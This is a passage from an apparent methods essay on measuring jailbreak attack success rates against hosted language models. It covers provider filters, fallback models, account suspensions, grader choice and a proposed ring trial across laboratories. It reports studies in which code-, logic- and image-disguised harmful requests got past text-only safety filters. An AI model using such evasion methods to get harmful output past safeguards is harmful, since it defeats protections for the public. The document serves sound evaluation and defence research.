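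$$\varepsilon\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}.$$

At $p=0.5$ this is five times as large as at $p=0.99$, so a borderline prompt needs about 1/25 as many tries. Borderline prompts are good for detecting that something has changed, but a team would still have to rerun its harmful prompts to find out whether the change affected them.

Buying the same model through two clouds helps locate the cause of a change in results. The team alternates requests between the clouds so that both receive the same prompts at about the same time. If the results agree at first and later only one cloud's results change, the likely cause is that cloud's software or filters. If both change together, the developer may have updated the model, or the team's grader may have changed. The team can check the grader by regrading old responses. If the two clouds disagree from the start, the team can't tell from this comparison which one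 serves the model as the developer intended.

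## Filters that the provider adds around the model

Two providers can run identical weights on identical software and still give a red team different attack success rates if their filters differ. The filters change the safety of the service, which depends on what reaches the attacker after filtering, but not the safety of the model, which depends on what it writes when attacked.

Anthropic sells the same underlying model as two products, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A request for malware could therefore fail on Fable and succeed on Mythos.

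### Where filters act and what the harness receives

A filter can reject a prompt before the model reads it, stop a response partway through, or withhold a finished response. The provider can also act against the account that sent the prompt. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that spread over many requests.

After a filter blocks content, the harness may receive an error code, an empty message, a stock refusal, truncated text, or a complete answer from another model. On Azure, the default filters act on content of medium severity or above, according to Varshney (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum. Microsoft's *Content filtering* explains how customers can change this setting. For Fable 5, the equivalent guides are Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* and, for Amazon's cloud customers, AWS's *Fallback credit for refused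 requests (beta)*.

| Service | Default | What the customer can change | How a block arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Blocks medium and high severity | The threshold for each category, separately for prompts and responses | An error for a prompt; "content_filter" as the stop reason for a response |
| Fable 5 on Anthropic's API | Classifiers on, no second model | Whether another model retries the request, and which one | A successful response with the stop reason "refusal" and either no text or partial text |
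| Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock | Classifiers on | The customer can resend the request to Opus 4.8 | A refusal, with a token that makes the retry cheaper |

A harness that checks only for errors would miss a block on Fable 5, because the server returns a success status. Anthropic advises customers to discard any partial text, which makes sense for an app, but a red team should grade that text because an attacker can read whatever arrived before the block.

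After a filter blocks an attempt, the result depends on the harness. Inspect normally sends the blocked attempt to the scorer, where it gets zero, which UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes as indistinguishable from a genuine failure. Users can set Inspect to report an error instead, or to let a second model answer. The second option works only on Anthropic's own API. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, Inspect gives a warning and ignores it. The same command can therefore return an answer from Opus 4.8 through one provider and an empty refusal through another.

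### Three success rates from 100 attacks

Suppose a team sends 100 attacks to a hosted model. Ten produce harmful responses, the model refuses 60, and a filter blocks 30.

| Treatment of the 30 blocks | ASR | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 10/100 = 10% | How often an attack on this service works |
| Drop | 10/70 = 14.3% | How often an attack works once it has passed the filter |
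| Count as successes | 40/100 = 40% | Nothing useful |

The third treatment can happen by accident if a keyword rule grades an empty message.

None of these figures is the model's ASR without the filter. If $q$ is the share of blocked attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, that rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{unfiltered}}=\frac{10+30q}{100}.$$

Since $q$ could be anything from 0 to 1, the unfiltered rate could be anywhere from 10% to 40%. Sending 10,000 attacks instead of 100 wouldn't narrow this range if the proportions stayed the same. Excluding blocked attacks assumes that $q$ is 14.3%, the rate for the attacks that passed. But the filter doesn't block at random. It may catch the attacks most likely to succeed, or blatant requests that the model would have refused anyway.

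The team can find $q$ by sending the blocked prompts to an unfiltered copy of the model, if one exists. Recording whether the filter blocked the prompt or the response also helps. A blocked response means that the model had already written something the filter classified as harmful, but the team can't tell from a blocked prompt how the model would have answered.

Evaluators who test ordinary abilities must also choose how to count blocked questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked ones, and 55.56% when blocks counted as wrong answers. The lower score moved it from second place to 94th. In red-teaming, counting blocks as failed attacks has the opposite effect and makes a model look safer.

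### Who produced the refusals

When a filtered service refuses a request, either the filter or the model may be responsible. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two. They placed WildGuard, a text filter, in front of two open-weight models that accept text and images, InternVL3 8B and Pixtral 12B. They sent each model 100 harmful requests from HarmBench in each of two disguises, one based on code and one on formal logic.

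WildGuard replaced every blocked request with a fixed refusal sentence, so the team could count its blocks exactly. A language model counted the refusals among the remaining responses. The filter's share is its blocks divided by all refusals, and it depended on what the filter could read:

| What the filter read | Blocks by the filter | Refusals by the model | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
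| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, without the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The 0% means that the filter never received the request. To confirm this, Zhang and colleagues tested two text-only filters on 100 undisguised requests. WildGuard blocked all 100 as text, and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81. Neither blocked any of them as images. Neither blocked any harmless images either, so the filters were failing to read the images rather than misjudging them.

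A service whose filter reads only text can still look safe against image attacks if the model itself refuses. InternVL3 refused 91 of 100 requests behind a text-only filter that blocked none of them, which made the filter appear effective. A filter that also read images blocked 99 of 100. Pixtral answered many of the same requests. Its attack success rate on images was 60% without a filter, 59% and 61% with the two text-only filters, and 2% with the filter that read images.

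The 99% figure is an artefact of the test. The evaluation software gave the filter the benchmark's original wording instead of the attacker's disguised request, which a real filter would receive. This lowered the ASR to 1%, compared with 25% to 48% when the filter received the disguised request. The program had only one field for the prompt, so it couldn't distinguish the two versions. The team examined the benchmark and four other programs and found similar risks, but no other published result that this error had inflated.

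Only the middle figure, 41–45%, describes a filter at work on disguised text, and it is a share of refusals, not of harm prevented. The team also measured the ASR without the filter, so its results can be used to test the two ways of counting blocks:

| Target and disguise | Blocked | ASR, blocks as failures | ASR, blocks dropped | ASR without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, code | 28 | 48% | 67% | 57% |
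| InternVL3, logic | 30 | 25% | 36% | 39% |
| Pixtral, code | 28 | 44% | 61% | 60% |
| Pixtral, logic | 30 | 31% | 44% | 51% |

Excluding blocked attempts gave an attack success rate (ASR) up to ten percentage points too high in one case and seven too low in another. The changes in ASR imply that between a third and two thirds of the blocked attacks would have succeeded without the filter, so it helped, but much less than the number of blocks suggests.

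The design rules out several other explanations. The team ran the open-weight target models itself, so no provider could have added a hidden filter. Each comparison used the same disguised text. The team chose this analysis after seeing its first data, but then registered its predictions and confirmed them on 20 new combinations. The model refusals are less certain than the blocks, because separate graders judged harm and refusal. For InternVL3 with the code disguise, the blocks, refusals and harmful responses add up to 110 out of 100, so the graders must have counted at least ten responses as both harmful and refusals.

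Zhang and colleagues count every empty response from a hosted model as a refusal. Blocked responses are therefore not counted as successful attacks, but the refusal count combines the provider's filtering with the model's own refusals. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, a provider's filter had already reduced the attack success rate for text to nearly zero, so another defence could barely lower it further.

### Attacks with and without filters

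In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ten attacks, seven models and six filters. They report each attack's success rate (ASR) without a filter and its pass rate, which is the share of attempts in which the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the response. The pass rate isn't an ASR, because it includes attempts that the model refused.

The two nearly coincide for TAP on Mistral 7B, where 98% of attempts succeeded without a filter. The ASR with a filter must then be within two points of the pass rate:

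| Filter | TAP attempts that passed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 28% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 8% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 11% | 12% |
| InjecGuard | 55% | 6% |
| OpenAI's o3, asked to detect harm | 1% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 2% | 100% |

Llama Guard lowered the attack success rate from 98% to at most 8% while flagging few harmless requests. PromptGuard lowered it to 2%, but that result is worthless because PromptGuard flagged everything. The harmless requests were deliberately close in topic to the harmful ones, so these filters would probably flag a smaller share of everyday traffic.

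Most of these attacks were not built to evade filters, so the results don't show how well the filters would work against an attacker who adapts to them. Some of the published figures are also impossible. For one attack on GPT-4o, OpenAI's service reportedly flags 76% of the prompts but lets 39% of the attempts pass, which can't both be true. The large reductions are still convincing, but the figures are too unreliable to establish small differences between filters.

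If a team grades responses with the same classifier and threshold that the provider uses to filter them, the filter will remove every response that the grader would count as a success. The measured attack success rate (ASR) will then be zero, however harmful the remaining responses are.

### When another model answers

When Fable 5 launched, the requests redirected from it to Opus 4.8 concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looked like attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

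Red-team traffic is very different from ordinary use. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on. In one test of attacks on coding agents, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 and 99% of those sent to the original Fable 5. The attack success rate from such a test mostly measures Opus 4.8, whatever model name the harness recorded.

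Classifiers sent 64% of a stronger attacker's requests to a fallback model. All of the attacker's successes came from that model, and none came from the 2,826 responses that Fable 5.1 wrote itself. This doesn't establish that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the redirected requests, because those requests had looked the most dangerous to the classifiers.

A fallback can make a service less safe than the model inside it. According to the system card passage that paddo quotes, Fable 5.1 with fallbacks measured slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. In the example with 100 attacks, the unfiltered rate was at least 10%. If another model answers the 30 blocked requests, that model may have produced some of the ten harmful responses, so the original model's unfiltered rate could be below 10%.

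A fallback can also affect later attempts. For about an hour after a conversation falls back, Anthropic's API sends later turns straight to the fallback model. One early block can therefore change which model the team is testing for the rest of the attack. Anthropic identifies the conversation by its opening messages, so a team that repeats an attack within the hour may get the fallback model from the start, which could distort a measurement of repeatability.

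The provider may also change the filter over time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks one reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August. Tests of Fable 5 in early June, July and late August therefore measured three different services with the same model name.

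### Suspended accounts

When a provider suspends an account during a test, every later attempt is missing from the results. Suppose a team plans 600 fraud requests followed by 400 hacking requests, and attacks succeed 5% of the time on the first group and 20% on the second. The full test would give an attack success rate (ASR) of 11%. If the provider suspends the account after 700 requests, the team has 50 successes and an ASR of 7.1%. If the harness records the 300 missing attempts as failures, the ASR falls to 5%.

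Sending the requests in random order solves this problem only if the suspension has nothing to do with the results. Suppose the provider closes an account as soon as one attack succeeds. With a true success rate of $p$ per attempt, the ASR that teams report would average

$$\frac{p\,\ln(1/p)}{1-p}.$$

For a true rate of 10%, this is about 26%. A team that succeeds on its first attempt reports 100%, and no team can continue long enough to correct a lucky start.

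Suspensions can also distort comparisons between attacks. A provider may suspend an account after 20 attempts at a conspicuous attack but allow 500 attempts at a discreet one, which gives the discreet attack more chances to succeed. The number of successes before suspension is the useful measure of the service's safety, since that is what an attacker with one account would get, though an attacker with many accounts would get more.

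### Whether filters belong in the test

Xin and colleagues argue that a jailbreak should count as successful only if it gets past the filters as well as the model. Users and attackers deal with the whole service, so tests of the model alone may overstate the danger. Anthropic likewise said it tested Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on so that the results would match what users experience.

The opposing argument is that filters hide weaknesses that return when someone hosts the model elsewhere. Pixtral's attack success rate (ASR) was 2% behind the filter that read images and 60% without it, and a reader who saw only the 2% could not have predicted the 60%. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the filters, so its unfiltered ASR is essential.

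For closed models, this argument is weaker because the developer controls the weights. The filtered rate is usually the better guide to what the public can extract. But the unfiltered rate is still relevant because some customers get fewer filters. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 doesn't include Fable 5's classifiers. The unfiltered rate also indicates how much harm to expect when an attack gets past the filter.

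A developer can measure the attack success rate (ASR) of both the model and the filtered service. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses Mythos to assess the model's underlying abilities and Fable to assess what the public gets, and specifies which one each section tested. Outside teams often can't switch off the filters, but they can publish separate counts of harmful responses, model refusals, blocked prompts and blocked responses, along with the filter settings, the date and the model that answered each request. Readers can then calculate the ASR of the service and, if no other model answered any requests, the range that contains the ASR of the model.

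## How a ring trial of red teaming would work

A ring trial would measure how much red-teaming results vary between teams. This variation remains unmeasured because nearly every study of graders, harnesses, scaffolds and providers involved only one team.

### The protocol and the test items

The organiser first defines the estimand, such as the share of 200 harmful requests that get a response meeting a written criterion of harm on a single try. The protocol then fixes everything that would change this quantity, including the attack, the stopping rule, the chat template, the system prompt, the sampling settings and the treatment of blocked attempts. Each laboratory supplies its own staff and machines and installs the software itself, because the trial is meant to measure the effect of those differences. The organiser should publish the protocol before the first run, so that nobody can choose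 a counting rule after seeing which one makes the results agree.

Every laboratory receives the same attack prompts and the same open-weight model. Each file comes with a checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes, so laboratories can confirm that their copies are identical, unlike ore samples, which always vary slightly. Using stored prompts tests only how laboratories send them and grade the model's responses. For attacks that search for new prompts, the trial needs a separate part in which each laboratory repeats the search.

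Each laboratory runs every set-up three times, in random order, so that a provider's update doesn't affect just one harness. It saves each raw response with its time, the reason it ended and any error code.

### What each comparison isolates

Suppose a laboratory sends the 200 prompts through each of three harnesses to each of three hosts, and runs each combination three times. Two hosts are commercial providers, and the third is the laboratory's own server. The 27 runs produce 5,400 responses. Three graders then judge every stored response, which gives 81 ASRs.

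| What the organiser compares | What stays the same | Source of variation | New responses for one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three runs | Laboratory, harness, host, grader | Chance variation between identical runs | 1,800 |
| Three graders | The stored responses | Grader | 0 |
| Three harnesses | Laboratory, host, grader | Harness | 1,800 |
| Three hosts | Laboratory, harness, grader | Serving differences and filters | 1,800 |
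| Several laboratories | Harness, host, grader | Laboratory | 5,400 |

Adding a fourth grader would require 5,400 more verdicts but no new attacks, and anyone with the stored responses could do it years later. Adding a fourth provider would require 1,800 new attempts. If the attack uses up to 60 responses per request, as some versions of PAIR do, that could mean 108,000 calls to the model. The laboratory would also need another account, which the provider might suspend, and would have to find out what the provider's filters do. If the laboratory waits, the provider may change or drop the model.

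If an attack uses a grader to decide when to stop, nobody can swap that grader afterwards, so the protocol has to treat it as part of the harness.

The self-hosted copy is the reference because the laboratory controls its weights, template and software and can run it without filters. Laboratories can also use it for an inexpensive check before the main runs. At temperature 0, on the same type of processor and with software that adds numbers in a fixed order, they should all get the same text. A mismatch suggests a fault such as a wrong template.

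If ten laboratories each ran the full design, they would collect 54,000 responses. If one ran the full design and the other nine each ran one common set-up three times, the total would be 10,800. The smaller version assumes that laboratories differ by about the same amount in every set-up, which could be wrong if, for example, one harness is unusually hard to install.

### Stand-ins for reference materials

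Chemists check their methods with certified reference materials, which have an established value and a stated uncertainty. Nobody can certify a model's ASR this way, but substitutes can test parts of the process.

The organiser can check the graders against a set of stored responses with agreed labels. Several people label each response without seeing any grader's verdict, and the organiser records how many chose each label. If the labellers split evenly on a response, neither verdict should count as a grader error.

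Reference samples also have to behave like the samples laboratories normally test. A grader that does well on short answers from small 2024 models may misgrade long transcripts from a current agent, so the reference set needs new responses for each new kind of target.

Laboratories can check their whole pipeline by testing a pair of models with a known difference in safety. Gautam and colleagues did this with normal models and copies altered so that they could not refuse. A laboratory that rates the altered copy as safer has made a mistake somewhere. But the difference is so large that even a poor pipeline could pass this check.

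An organiser could make the test harder by using a server that sends a random 10% of requests to the altered copy. If the normal model has an ASR of 5% and the altered copy 85%, the mixture should have an ASR of 13% with one try per request. The organiser could see which laboratories detect this difference of eight percentage points.

### Scoring laboratories

Proficiency testing uses shared items to assess the laboratories instead of the method. The usual score is

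$$z=\frac{x-X}{\sigma},$$

where $x$ is the laboratory's result, $X$ is the assigned value and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation that the organiser considers acceptable. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score beyond 3 in either direction calls for action. Here are the scores for the four invented teams from the earlier example, with $\sigma$ set at 5 points:

| Team | ASR | $z$ if $X$ is the teams' mean (30%) | $z$ if $X$ is a reference run (22%) |
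|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22% | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| B | 32% | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| C | 23% | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| D | 43% | 2.6 | 4.2 |

Using the mean as the assigned value can penalise the only team that did the test correctly, so a careful run on the self-hosted copy is usually a better choice. The organiser also needs to set $\sigma$ in advance, because if $\sigma$ were the standard deviation of the four averages, no team could score above 1.5, however wrong its result.

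Medical laboratories sometimes give proficiency samples to their most experienced staff or check the samples more carefully than usual. A red team could do the same, so a good score shows what the team can do rather than what it normally does.

### How many laboratories a trial needs

A laboratory can get a useful score with few other participants, but estimating how much laboratories differ takes many more. With $L$ laboratories and $n$ runs each, an approximate 95% interval for the between-laboratory standard deviation has the limits

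$$\sqrt{\frac{(L-1)\,s_{\bar y}^2}{\chi^2}-\frac{s_r^2}{n}},$$

where $s_{\bar y}^2$ is the variance of the laboratory averages and $s_r^2$ the repeatability variance. For $\chi^2$, the organiser inserts the 97.5th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with $L-1$ degrees of freedom to get the lower limit, and the 2.5th percentile to get the upper one.

For the four teams, the percentiles are 9.35 and 0.216, which gives the earlier interval of about 5 to 36 points. If ten laboratories had the same spread, the percentiles would be 19.0 and 2.70, and the interval would run from 6.6 to 17.8 points.

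These intervals determine how far apart two laboratories' results can be before anyone should suspect a real difference. With four laboratories, that limit could be from 16 to about 100 points, which is useless because percentages span only 100 points. With ten laboratories, it could be from 19 to 50 points.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Government AI institutes have come closest to running a ring trial. Their network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). UK AISI (2026) lists ten members.

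The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a pilot from October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks, using two harnesses, Inspect and Moonshot. On a set of school maths problems, the model first scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. The institutes compared code and transcripts, and traced the differences to length limits and to how each harness extracted the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

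The correction reduced the standard deviation between institutes from 3.4 to 0.9 points. The 3.4-point figure is probably the better guide to how much published results vary, because a team working alone can't find its mistakes by comparing logs with two others. With only three institutes, the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 1.8 to 21 points.

Scores on a reading test ranged from 73.3% to 82.7%, mostly because the institutes had deliberately used different prompts. The pilot had the basic structure of a ring trial, with independent teams measuring the same item, but it tested ability instead of safety, left important settings to each institute and reported no repeated runs.

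The second exercise tested safety. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, with prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property as well as jailbreaks. Singapore's institute ran the tests in every language, and the main findings come from that single run. Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts with slightly different software or hardware, which allows a comparison between laboratories for those two languages.

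Japan's part of the exercise shows why labelling should be blind. Its staff judged 81 of 400 responses from one model unacceptable. The automated grader caught 41 of these, and 11 of the 30 unacceptable responses from the other model, with no false alarms on either. The lack of false alarms is hard to interpret, because the staff could see the grader's verdicts and may have followed them.

In the third exercise, in July 2025, the main labelling sheet did not show the graders' verdicts (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). People and graders disagreed on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the language and the grader, compared with at most 18.9% in the second exercise. The third exercise tested agents, whose behaviour is harder to judge, but leaving the verdicts off the sheet may explain part of the increase.

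In the cybersecurity part of this exercise, the UK, the EU and Australia came very close to a ring trial. They ran the same two open models on the same two sets of hacking puzzles, with the same baseline settings and ten attempts per puzzle. Each institute then varied different settings, such as the temperature or the available tools. This produced the kind of data needed to measure differences between institutes, but the statistical model that Seah and colleagues chose has terms for these settings and none for the institute. A difference between institutes could therefore be mistaken for an effect of temperature, unless the analysts compare each institute's variations with its own baseline.

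The exercise also found a kind of error that a ring trial would miss. One puzzle's instructions were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Every laboratory using the puzzle would get the same error, so someone has to read the transcripts as well.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined the ten members' roles in these three exercises, the only ones the network had published. The leading institutes always ran the models, while Kenya and Canada have no documented runs. Canada contributed translations, labels and analysis, and Kenya also wrote new fraud tasks. Dividing the work this way is efficient, but a ring trial needs laboratories to duplicate each other's work.

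The same problem applies to the American and British institutes' tests of OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. NIST, the US standards agency, said they ran "separate but complementary tests". In July 2026, the network took a step towards a common protocol by publishing guidance on how to run, track and debug an evaluation (NAAIMES, 2026).

### Tests by companies and industry groups

In mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. The companies didn't run a common set of tests, so the exercise was closer to an outside review than a ring trial. A rival has less reason than the developer to overlook a model's faults, but may also be less skilled at setting the model up.

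AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, does the reverse by applying one procedure to many models. MLCommons' *French (France) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)* rates Llama 3.1 405B as "Good" overall. The boundaries between grades seem to be multiples of a reference system's failure rate. For defamation, they are 37.5%, 18.8% and 6.3%, which fits 3, 1.5 and 0.5 times a reference rate of 12.5%.

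A ring trial could copy AILuminate's use of a reference, although AILuminate isn't a ring trial itself because one organisation carries out the official tests. If a laboratory's grader misses half the real failures of both the tested model and the reference, the ratio between their failure rates stays the same. False alarms can change the ratio, so the method works best with a grader that raises few of them.

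### Whether to make reproducibility compulsory

In May 2026, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, proposed a rule for one of the largest machine-learning conferences. It would cover papers claiming that a highly capable model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately protected. The team argues that the safety claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to check. Authors would have to list each such claim, describe the exact system tested and assign the claim to one of three tiers:

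| Tier | What the authors share | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Enough prompts, code, grading criteria and version details to rerun the test | Ordinary empirical conclusions |
| Controlled | Private access for reviewers and a public summary | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | A public explanation of why even private review is impossible | Context only, not a decision to release a model |

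In the first year, authors would only answer extra questions on the conference's existing checklist. Then, in a pilot, a confidential panel would review at most five papers per conference cycle. Later, accepted papers would carry labels such as "Publicly Reproducible".

The proposal would make it possible to rerun more tests, but it wouldn't require anyone to do so. A paper could carry the "Publicly Reproducible" label before a second team had tried to reproduce it. Authors would also have to report confidence intervals, but an interval from one laboratory leaves out the variation between laboratories. Ring trials would therefore still be needed, and the proposal would provide good material for them.

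Its reach is also limited because developers publish many of the results behind their release decisions in system cards, which don't need a conference's approval. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their most important technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it legitimacy. This may be true of research papers, but a company can release a model without publishing one.

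Published attacks can help attackers, which is the main reason for the controlled tier. Medical ethics boards and teams that handle software flaws already review material they can't publish. A ring trial could also publish each verdict under a prompt number, without the prompt or response, so that anyone could recalculate the variances. But prompts stay secret only on servers the laboratory controls. A laboratory that sends a secret prompt to a commercial model may be giving that prompt to the company under test.

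Developers withdraw models, sometimes within weeks. Once a closed model is gone, new graders can still score its stored responses, but nobody can repeat the attack. Models with open weights avoid this problem. A trial on an open model can show how consistently laboratories carry out a method, which can help them interpret later tests on closed models. It helps less if the closed model has a much lower attack success rate or strong filters.

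The 2024 pilot took about two months, with weekly meetings. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that agreeing on prompts and using Inspect from the start made the cybersecurity part of the second exercise faster to review. Ring trials take too long to run before every model release, but laboratories only need to test a method once and repeat the trial when they change the method substantially.

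Developers can train a model on a fixed set of prompts, so a trusted third party should keep the prompts secret and replace some of them each round. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a government service that grades models on exclusive data. In Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, entrants submit code, which the organisers run on recorded model responses they have never released. Laboratories could likewise submit their graders to be tested on secret, labelled responses.

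New prompts make results less comparable between rounds, but not between laboratories in the same round. If a model does much better on old public prompts than on equally difficult sealed ones, its developer may have trained on the public set.

The third party also has to be independent. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports questions about outside evaluators' independence as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with them. Vishwarupe and colleagues would limit their panel to unaffiliated academics and staff of government institutes, and exclude anyone who had worked with the authors in the past five years. These restrictions seem a sensible minimum, though they leave few qualified people.

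### What a report should record

Even without a ring trial, a report can give other teams enough information to repeat the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, and Vishwarupe and colleagues designed their list of claims to fit with it. A report of any ASR should record at least:

- the claim, the criterion for success, and whether the rate is per try or per request, with the number of tries
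- the request set and its version, or a checksum and the name of the holder if the set is sealed
- the exact model, its numerical precision if known, the provider, and the dates of the test
- the filters and their settings, and whether another model could answer blocked requests
- the attack, the harness and any scaffold, with version numbers, settings and stopping rule
- the system prompt, chat template, temperature and maximum response length, or a note that the provider controls them
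- the grader's model, version, prompt and cutoff, with its true and false positive rates on this target and the number of human labels behind them
- separate counts of harmful responses, model refusals, blocked prompts, blocked responses, errors and missing attempts
- the number of complete runs, the verdict on each prompt in each run, and the sources of variation that the confidence interval covers
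- where the raw responses are and who may regrade them
- whether an independent team has repeated the test, and what it found
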